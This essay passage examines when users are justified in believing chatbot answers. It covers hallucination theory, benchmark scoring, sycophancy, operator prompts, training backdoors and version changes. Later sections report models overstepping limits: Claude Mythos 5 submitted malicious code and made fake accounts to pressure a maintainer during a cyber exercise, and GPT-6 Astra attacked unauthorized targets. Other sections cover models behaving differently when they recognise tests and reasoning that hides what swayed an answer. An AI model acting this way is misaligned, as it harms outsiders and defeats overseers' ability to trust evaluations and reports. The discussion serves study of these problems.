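Suppose a good test shows that the chatbot is wrong about 2% of questions like this one. A ticket in a lottery with 50 tickets and one winner has the same chance of winning. Many philosophers think the ticket holder should believe only that the ticket will very probably lose, not that it will lose. But most people would simply believe a pharmacist who was wrong 2% of the time. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, quote Gilbert Harman's 1968 observation that we can learn something from a newspaper but can't learn that we will lose a lottery from the odds, even when the newspaper is more likely to be wrong.

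In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith proposes that the difference is which errors would need explaining. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if, given that evidence, the claim could be false only because of something abnormal. Smith imagines a computer that chooses its background colour at random, red once in a million times and otherwise blue. Its owner knows the odds but is in the next room and can't see the screen, while Bruce can see that the screen is blue but doesn't know the odds.

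Bruce is more likely to be wrong than the owner, since he could be hallucinating or a coloured light could be shining on the screen. But if Bruce is wrong, there has to be an explanation of this kind, whereas the owner would be wrong just because the computer happened to choose red. Smith concludes that Bruce, but not the owner, is justified in believing that the screen is blue.

A pharmacist's mistake usually has an explanation too, such as a misread label, but a chatbot's mistake may not. Because its choice of words is partly random, a chatbot might answer a question correctly 49 times out of 50 and wrongly once, with no more explanation for the error than for a lottery win. Or it might answer the same question wrongly every time because its training text confused two drugs. Smith's account seems to imply that a user has better justification for believing a chatbot whose errors are all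 consistent. This is odd, since the user could catch a random error by asking again but not a consistent one.

In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann objects that statistics can sometimes give normic support. In his example, climate change threatens 98% of insects, and we would expect an explanation if the bark beetle were not among them. No explanation is needed if a randomly picked insect is one of the unthreatened 2%. Likewise, it isn't surprising if an answer picked at random from a test is wrong. But if a chatbot is right about 98% of drug pairs and wrong about two of the most common drugs, we would want to know why. So whether a 2% error rate resembles a lottery depends partly on how the question was selected.

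Littlejohn and Dutant's main objection uses a case closer to that of someone who relies on a chatbot every day. In an eye test, you read out a long series of clear letters. The doctor then says that you made exactly one mistake, but not which. It seems that you may still believe that the third letter was an E. Littlejohn and Dutant argue that unless Smith revises his theory in a way that has serious drawbacks, it implies that the doctor's remark either defeats all of these beliefs or defeats some and not others for reasons you couldn't detect. If it defeated them all, we could hardly believe anything in a newspaper, since we know that newspapers contain mistakes we won't spot. A caseworker gets the same kind of news when an auditor says that one of the last 50 summaries was wrong, but not which.

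A small error rate is better understood as a measure of how strong a reason is than as something that cancels it. Learning that the rate is 2% strengthens the reason for a user who had assumed 10%, and is a partial defeater for one who had assumed that the chatbot was never wrong. The person with the sore back can treat the reply as 98% likely to be true and ask whether that is enough to justify taking a tablet they could do without. They don't have to settle whether they may believe the reply outright.

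But 98% is the right figure only if the average applies to their question. Suppose the benefits office finds that 20 of 1,000 summaries left out something decisive, 18 of them from the 100 longest files. The error rate is 2% overall, but 18% for the longest files and about 0.2% for the rest. A caseworker who knows only the average has no special reason to distrust the summary of a 150-page file, but for one who knows the breakdown, the file's length is an undercutting defeater.

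### A test for bad news

Someone who hears bad news about a source can ask which reason to believe the source it cancels, for which claims, and what would restore that reason. The table applies these questions to three examples.

| Bad news | Ground it cancels | Claims affected | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone changed "sertraline" to "cetirizine" | The reply was about the right drug | This reply | Asking again with the right name |
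| The software skips the last pages of long files | The summary covers the whole file | Summaries of long files | A repair, followed by a test on long files |
| The supplier faked the chatbot's test results | The published score | Everything the user believed because of the score | A new test by someone independent |

Evidence against a source often leaves other reasons to trust it intact. A user who has compared 60 of the chatbot's answers with official leaflets still has that record after learning that the supplier faked its test results. A person can also regain a belief without regaining trust in its source. If a pharmacist confirms that an occasional tablet is fine, the person with the sore back can take one, but a single confirmed answer gives them little reason to believe what the chatbot says about the next medicine.

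## How hallucination weakens the grounds for belief

Most people who use chatbots have heard that they sometimes make things up. Unlike a faked test result, this counts against every model, so a user can't avoid the problem by switching to another product. How much it should reduce their trust depends on which answers a model tends to invent and whether the invented answers look different from the rest.

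### Why models guess

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training makes some errors of this kind unavoidable, and that post-training then fails to teach models to admit ignorance.

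Their argument about pre-training compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort the pile, because it assigns every statement a probability. We put a statement with the valid ones if its probability is above a certain threshold, and with the errors if it isn't. A model that hardly ever generated errors would give them very low probabilities, so it would sort the pile well. If a model can't sort statements of some kind well, it must therefore generate errors of that kind. The result is

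*g* ≥ 2*s* − *v*/*e* − *δ*,

where *g* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, *s* is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, *v* and *e* are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays *v*/*e* is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pre-training also keeps *δ* small, since it adjusts the model until its probabilities roughly match the text. So if a model sorts 10% of statements about birthdays wrongly, it will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it generates them.

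This holds even if the training text contains no errors. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be very bad at predicting text, which is the purpose of pre-training.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pre-training should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

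The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, roughly a fifth of her future sightings will be of species she has never seen. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom get it wrong.

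Drug interactions are less arbitrary than birthdays, so a model that has seen many warnings about antidepressants like sertraline can often generalise correctly to a similar drug. Still, the theory suggests that the person with the sore back is fairly safe in believing that taking ibuprofen with sertraline can cause bleeding, because so many pages mention it. They should be more careful about two rare drugs whose interaction appears in a single case report.

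Some errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D. Step-by-step reasoning can fix mistakes like this, but it can't supply a fact the model never encountered, such as a person's birthday.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want high scores on popular benchmarks, and most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model can therefore earn points by guessing but not by admitting ignorance. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

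They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions would state a confidence threshold *t* and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, with one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). The table shows what a model can expect from answering under different penalties.

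| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The person with the sore back would want a high penalty, because a false reassurance could cause bleeding, while "I don't know" would mean a trip to the pharmacy. A model tuned for the first row will answer anyway.

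Some tests have begun to reward models for hallucinating less. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its main index on how many factual questions a model gets right and 5% on how rarely it hallucinates. In September, the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the Google model's gains on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have some reason to reduce guessing, although the index still marks another 1,000 questions simply as right or wrong.

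Two replies to this theory bear on what it can show a user. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the underlying mathematical framework, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, counts as true only what the source documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it makes a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version allows any definition of error but assumes that the training text is free of errors. It acknowledges that real text contains falsehoods, so the true error rate may be higher than the minimum it derives.

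Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think hallucination has a deeper cause than marking schemes. They argue that a model draws true and false sentences from the same distribution of probable text, so its output is normally ungrounded, and an answer is true when probable wording happens to match the facts. Kalai and colleagues counter the general claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. That system would be too limited to sell as a chatbot, but recent measurements suggest that training makes a large difference to how often a model guesses.

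### Measured rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience v1.1 is a set of 3,000 factual questions that models must answer without search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In November, the firm reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

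Users care more about how often the answers they receive are right. One can calculate this for the two Gemini models because the firm also reports that Carbon got 58% of the questions right, ten percentage points more than Argon. The last row of the table shows an imaginary model with Carbon's knowledge and GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to guess.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of its answers that are right |
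|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Carbon's knowledge with a 59% hallucination rate | 58% | 25% | 17% | 70% |

Carbon and the imaginary model know the same things, but a user has much better reason to believe Carbon because it usually declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Carbon knows more than Argon but also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. The questions are difficult, so answers to everyday questions should be right more often.

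News reports of such figures can also be unreliable. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites the same benchmark, but the firm published a rate of 11% for Carbon and a rate close to 4.2% for Argon.

Models hallucinate less when they are given the relevant text. Voss reports that a July test of simple summaries by the software company Vectara found hallucination rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for GPT-5.4, both older models. This is somewhat reassuring for the benefits office, but a test for unsupported statements won't catch a summary that leaves out the decisive letter. Search helps with facts the model lacks, though Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

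Chatbots can also mislead without inventing anything. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable and that the chatbots did not repeat the main false claims on its more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A claimant in Scotland could get an answer that is correct only for England, and may not know that the rules differ.

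AI models make some errors even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four close variants of a question. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

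The five models could nearly always answer, since every group yielded at least one success in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about written questions on medicines. The researchers also chose only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, which makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

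### Whether readers notice

A high error rate does more damage when readers can't spot the wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read answers and explanations from several models and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

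The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the probability the model had assigned to its answer. This brought readers' estimates closer to the truth and helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. So the models' probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the ordinary wording didn't convey it. The models in the study are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty better, but readers' habit of taking length as a sign of knowledge has probably changed less.

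Post-training can also make a model's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart that compares the two for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. They matched well after pre-training, but less well after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

Asking a model which subjects it is bad at may not help either. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) showed models two examples of a kind of visual question and asked what percentage of 100 similar questions they would get right. When two kinds of question were compared, the models' forecasts identified the harder one in only 52% of pairs, close to chance. Other models' average results would have identified it in 94%. The forecasts averaged about 84% whether or not the model had answered the example questions correctly. These questions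 were about images, and models may judge their knowledge of medicines better, but a user would need evidence of that before relying on a chatbot's account of its own weaknesses.

### What happens to each ground for belief

A follower of Hume judges the next answer by the record of similar ones. As we have seen, users mostly check easy questions, and the theory of hallucination explains why this makes their records overstate the model's reliability. The facts a user can easily look up are mostly ones that many people have written about, which a model is most likely to get right. When the training text contains little about a subject, the model is more likely to guess, and the user is less likely to find a source to check the answer against. A user deciding whether to trust an answer about an obscure drug would therefore learn more from checking 20 answers about other obscure drugs than from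 checking 200 about common ones.

The user also cannot assume that a model that succeeds at hard questions will succeed at easy ones, the way we would assume that a pharmacist who can explain a rare drug interaction can read the label on a bottle. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models sometimes fail to count objects or read a sign, and they contrast these failures with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

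Hallucination weakens the case for trusting by default in a different way. Even a hearer who is entitled to believe a speaker by default should watch for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy, such as vagueness. A person who only half remembers a birthday will often say "some time in autumn", which is true and also warns the hearer not to rely on them for the exact day. A model that has learned to guess because guessing raises test scores will name a day. If it does so whether or not it knows the date, neither the precision of its answer nor its lack of hesitation is evidence that it knows.

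Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it "Epistemia" when plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, so readers feel they know something without having judged it. They report no experiments on readers, but the results on length and confidence fit their description.

A changing story is another familiar sign that a witness doesn't know the answer. Most chatbot users never see this sign because they ask only once. Someone who asks Full Fact's questions on Sunday doesn't see Monday's better answer. Asking again in a fresh conversation can reveal the inconsistency, as it did when a chatbot gave three different birthdays for Kalai, and researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and it may give conflicting answers to a question it gets right on 97% of tries. So consistent answers are weak evidence of knowledge,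 and a single inconsistency is fairly weak evidence of ignorance.

For a user who would otherwise have trusted a chatbot's confident replies completely, learning all this is a partial undercutting defeater.

Reliabilists don't require the user to notice anything, so the reply's misleading appearance matters less to them. Their difficulty is that a chatbot's reliability varies greatly with the question. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score on *Humanity's First Exam*, 92.4%. Of the harder factual questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59%. "Believing what GPT-6.2 Astra says" therefore covers several processes with very different success rates.

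The generality problem also becomes more pressing, because the error rate depends partly on how often a fact appears in the training text. If a process had to be right 95% of the time to justify a belief, Gemini 4 Argon's answers on AA-Omniscience would qualify, while Carbon's would narrowly miss. But those rates are averages over 3,000 questions. A user may be justified in believing even a model that guesses freely if the fact appears throughout the training text, and unjustified in believing Argon if the fact never appears there. The user can't tell from the reply which kind of fact they have asked about.

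### Reasons for more trust

Developers have clearly made progress, though it is hard to say how much. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience. The best rates in October were far lower, but Artificial Analysis had by then removed some questions, added others and corrected ambiguous ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Newer models don't always guess less. On the current questions, OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

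The low rates of the Gemini models matter more than the general trend because a user can learn something from whether a model answers at all, provided it sometimes declines. If a model says "I don't know" to half of the difficult questions, the fact that it answers this one is evidence that the answer is right. A user can test whether a chatbot ever does this by asking a few questions that nobody could answer, such as the birthday of an invented person. Passing this test would count only slightly in its favour, since made-up names may be easier to recognise than real gaps in its knowledge.

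Links to sources help more directly. Marchal and colleagues include falsifiability among the properties that should earn an AI agent trust, and a link lets users discover that an answer is wrong, but only if they open it. Voss describes an October study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked platforms made errors in their citations more often than in their answers. On those platforms, an unopened link adds little reason to believe the answer, though reading the linked page can still settle the question.

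The alternative to a chatbot may also be worse than people assume. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on human examiners, including those who mark the clinical part of the MRCP, an exam that British doctors take on the way to becoming specialists. Differences in how strict the examiners were changed about one in 25 results between pass and fail. In another study, 28 people who marked computing work with the same written criteria hardly agreed. The credentials that give a patient reason to trust a doctor therefore contain some error too.

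These are errors in marking, and they don't show how often doctors or pharmacists give wrong advice about medicines. A fair comparison would require asking pharmacists and chatbots the same questions, including obscure ones, and counting "I'll look that up" as better than a wrong answer. A pharmacist loses nothing by giving that reply, and the patient learns to be careful about the question.

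## How undisclosed training weakens the grounds for belief

When users have a reason to believe a chatbot, they are making an inference, for example from its past answers to its next one. Experiments now show that things users can't see often make such inferences fail. A user who learns this has an undercutting defeater, though usually only a partial one. Not knowing how the developer trained the chatbot isn't a defeater in itself.

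Heersmink and colleagues distinguish opacity about the data a model learned from from opacity about the algorithm that produces its answers. They add that a conversation that flows easily can encourage trust regardless of how the answers are produced. Separating five hidden things helps someone decide what to believe, because each could undermine a different inference.

| What the user can't see | Inference it can break |
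|---|---|
| The training data | From a high test score to knowledge of the subject |
| The goals the developer rewarded | From the chatbot's agreement to the truth of the user's opinion |
| The operator's instructions | From a model's record in one product to its answers in another |
| Changes between versions | From past answers to the next answer |
| The computation behind an answer | From the reasons a chatbot displays to the soundness of its answer |

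### Training data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, using 100 items such as the main sources of their training data and whether they publish a log of changes. The average score was just over 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

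The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria. It also included xAI for the first time, which lowered the average. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. The index covered models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Their makers have since replaced these models, so the index is better evidence about the companies' habits than about any current chatbot.

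A high transparency score means that outsiders can find out how the company built the model, not that the model's answers are true. Knowing how it was built may help them judge other evidence about the model, such as its test scores. If a test's questions and answers were in the training text, the model may have scored well by memorising them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

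Suppose a model gets 90% on a test about medicines, and that it gets every question it has seen before right. If a share *o* of the questions was in its training text, its accuracy on the others is

(0.9 − *o*) / (1 − *o*).

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of drug questions and correctly answers every question that was in its training text. Its accuracy on questions it hasn't seen is 90% if there was no overlap, 80% if half the test questions were in the training text, and 50% if four-fifths were. A user who sees only the score can't tell which figure applies to a new question. Some overlap is harmless, since a model that has read the official leaflet on ibuprofen should do well on questions about ibuprofen. Overlap becomes a problem when someone treats the score as a guide to drugs that the test didn't cover.

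Somebody might also plant text in the training data on purpose. In October 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. The research studied backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the conversation. A user could check 300 answers and find no errors because none of the questions contained the trigger. The possibility of an attack is a weak reason to doubt the reply about ibuprofen, because it doesn't show that anyone has carried one out on that subject. It is a stronger reason for a bank or a ministry to doubt a model's answers, because such institutions have enemies who would attempt an attack.

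### Rewarding approval

Suppose a developer asks people to compare two replies to a user who writes that one ibuprofen is surely fine with sertraline. One reply warmly agrees. The other warns of stomach bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist. A rater who knows pharmacology will prefer the warning, but one who doesn't may prefer the agreement, which is friendlier and sounds just as well informed. Training then makes replies like the preferred one more probable, whatever the rater's reason was. Over many comparisons, this pushes the model towards truth on subjects the raters understand and towards agreement on subjects they don't. Users are most likely to defer on the subjects that raters don't understand.

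Sycophancy is a model's tendency to echo a user's opinion even when it is wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model friendlier makes it more sycophantic. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content and accuracy the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

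The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's public summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing prevents heart attacks. Most models will call it a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is an "interesting response" to a heart attack.

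The warm models' higher error rates seem to come from the friendliness and not just the extra training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Someone who compared the published scores of a warm model and its original would therefore usually see no sign of the added errors.

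The models in the experiment learned from rewritten replies, not from ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that raters' approval causes sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, or that models may pick up the habit from human conversations in which kindness and honesty conflict. They also note that companies may use more sophisticated training than the experiment did. But OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy, so the problem has occurred in a real product.

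If the person with the sore back lets the chatbot know that they hope to take the tablet, its approval becomes weaker evidence, because a sycophantic chatbot would probably approve it anyway. Asking neutrally should help, but the user can't undo a general tendency to give pleasant answers.

Rewarding persuasion can also lower accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to change their minds. In some conversations, a second model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates, picking the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With two open models, this selection made conversations more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

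Training the same two models to imitate successful conversations had the opposite effect on accuracy. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, with no significant gain in persuasion. The researchers also told one model to use made-up information, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. The falsehoods were therefore probably a by-product of how the models persuaded people, which was mainly by making many factual claims. Models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong, so a reader who takes many factual claims as a sign of knowledge could easily be misled.

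### Instructions from the operator

Many businesses build a chatbot on another company's model. The business, called the operator, gives the model instructions before the conversation starts, in a system prompt that the user usually doesn't see. An operator might tell the model to keep its answers short or to recommend the operator's own products.

Such instructions can change a model's accuracy without any new training. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-4o different instructions about how to persuade people. When the instructions emphasised facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. At those rates, each conversation would contain more than nine false claims on average, compared with about two at most under the other instructions.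 A user who saw the instructions would probably have expected the emphasis on evidence to make the model more accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm could reduce its accuracy, though less consistently than training did. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in one model. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model that did well in an independent test, and tells it to be "warm and encouraging". Customers who read about the test may reasonably suppose that the result applies to the chain's chatbot. It might, but nobody tested the model with those instructions.

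Hackenburg's models had instructions to argue for one side, while most operators presumably want their customers to get correct answers. The models' error rates therefore don't carry over to a pharmacy's chatbot. But harmless instructions can also lead to omissions. If the supplier of the benefits office's software told the model never to exceed one page, that might explain why a summary omits a decisive letter, and neither the caseworker nor the claimant would see the instruction.

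### A record that belongs to an older version

A follower of Hume trusts a source because of its record, but that record supports trust only if the source is still the same. Developers often change a model without changing the product's name. In the persuasion experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were the same size and differed only in their post-training. They could compare the versions because they had access to each by date, but someone who used an app in both months may have noticed no difference.

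Suppose the person with the sore back collected their 60 correct answers at five a week for 12 weeks, and the developer replaced the model after week ten. Only ten of the answers came from the present version. Those ten alone show only that its error rate is below about 26%, whereas 60 answers from one version would show that it is below about 5%.

The earlier 50 answers are still some evidence about the new version, because successive versions usually share much of their training and design. How strong that evidence is depends on what the developer changed. A log of changes would help, especially if it recorded whether the developer had tested the new version on medicines. The transparency index includes both a change log and a policy on versions among its 100 items.

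A newer version of an AI system is often at least as capable as the old one, but it can be worse in other ways. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and conduct can get worse too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorized targets in simulated security exercises more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A company that had seen the older models behave well would have been wrong to assume that the new one would behave at least as well.

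### When a model recognises a test

A good test result supports trust only if the model behaves in ordinary use much as it did in the test. That is in doubt if the model can tell tests from ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 20% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see it break instructions in only 2% of them. If the real rate is *e* and the model recognises a share *q* of tests, evaluators will observe a rate of *e*(1 − *q*). They can't work out *e* without an estimate of *q*, and running more tests of the same kind won't provide one.

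A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity evaluations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given it internet access, and the cyberattack safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

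Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

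That second finding matters for anyone who judges a model by its answers to direct questions. A chatbot might likewise warn about ibuprofen when asked about the interaction, yet include ibuprofen in a week-long plan for managing back pain. The AISI study didn't test whether chatbots do this with medicines, but the finding is a reason to prefer tests that resemble the actual task.

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. So two organisations with far better access than any user drew different conclusions from good behaviour in a test. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, and Järviniemi and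 colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated.

Test recognition is probably less of a problem for factual questions. Recognising a quiz might make a model guess more readily or take more care, but it can't help the model recall a birthday it never learned. For the person with the sore back, it matters more that test questions are usually neat and impersonal, while real users mention that they feel low and say what they hope to hear. The warm models did worst with such messages, so their standard test scores would be misleading even if they didn't recognise the tests.

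### Whether looking inside helps

If the user could see how a chatbot reached its answer, they might not need to know how its developer trained it. Many chatbots display some reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It often did so in less than 20% of cases.

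Suppose the person with the sore back adds that their sister, a nurse, thinks one tablet is fine. The chatbot might then approve the tablet because of the sister's opinion, but explain its answer with sensible paragraphs about doses and stomach linings. The person can still look up the claims in that explanation. But the explanation is poor evidence that the chatbot reached its answer by considering those claims, so it adds less support than the same explanation from a pharmacist would.

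Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can learn less from what a model writes down when it can work out more in this way. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

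The alternative is interpretability research, which examines the activity inside a network. Lindsey describes a change of plan at Anthropic, whose interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that monitor a model's internal activity for problems the model doesn't put into words. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

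These tools may become very useful for catching a model that is misbehaving, but they offer less to someone who wants to know about ibuprofen, because a model with no hidden motive can still repeat a mistake from its training text. A tool that could distinguish facts the model had learned well from guesses would help that user more. Even then, the user couldn't run the tool on a commercial chatbot and would have to trust someone else's report of the result.

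### People are opaque too

One could object that all of this applies to pharmacists too. The person with the sore back doesn't know what goes on in the pharmacist's brain, what the pharmacist's parents rewarded, or whether a manager has told the pharmacist to recommend the shop's own brand. People want others to like them, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they often soften difficult truths or tell white lies to keep the peace. People also give mistaken explanations of their own choices. If not knowing such things were enough to remove our reason to believe someone, we could hardly believe anyone.

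We don't need to see inside a source to trust it, but with people, our general knowledge makes up for what we can't see. A pharmacist who knew about stomach bleeding on Monday will almost certainly know about it on Friday, because nobody can retrain them overnight. We also know from experience when people are tempted to be less than honest, so a novelist knows that their mother may not give an honest opinion of a manuscript.

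Experience with people is an unreliable guide to how models behave. In the warmth experiments, the warm models' extra errors did not change significantly when users expressed closeness to the model, and they fell from 7.4 points to 5.2 when users expressed admiration or deference. A user who relied on experience with people would have been on guard at the wrong moments, because most people would expect a friend to find honesty harder than a stranger does, and an expert to be more careless after some flattery.

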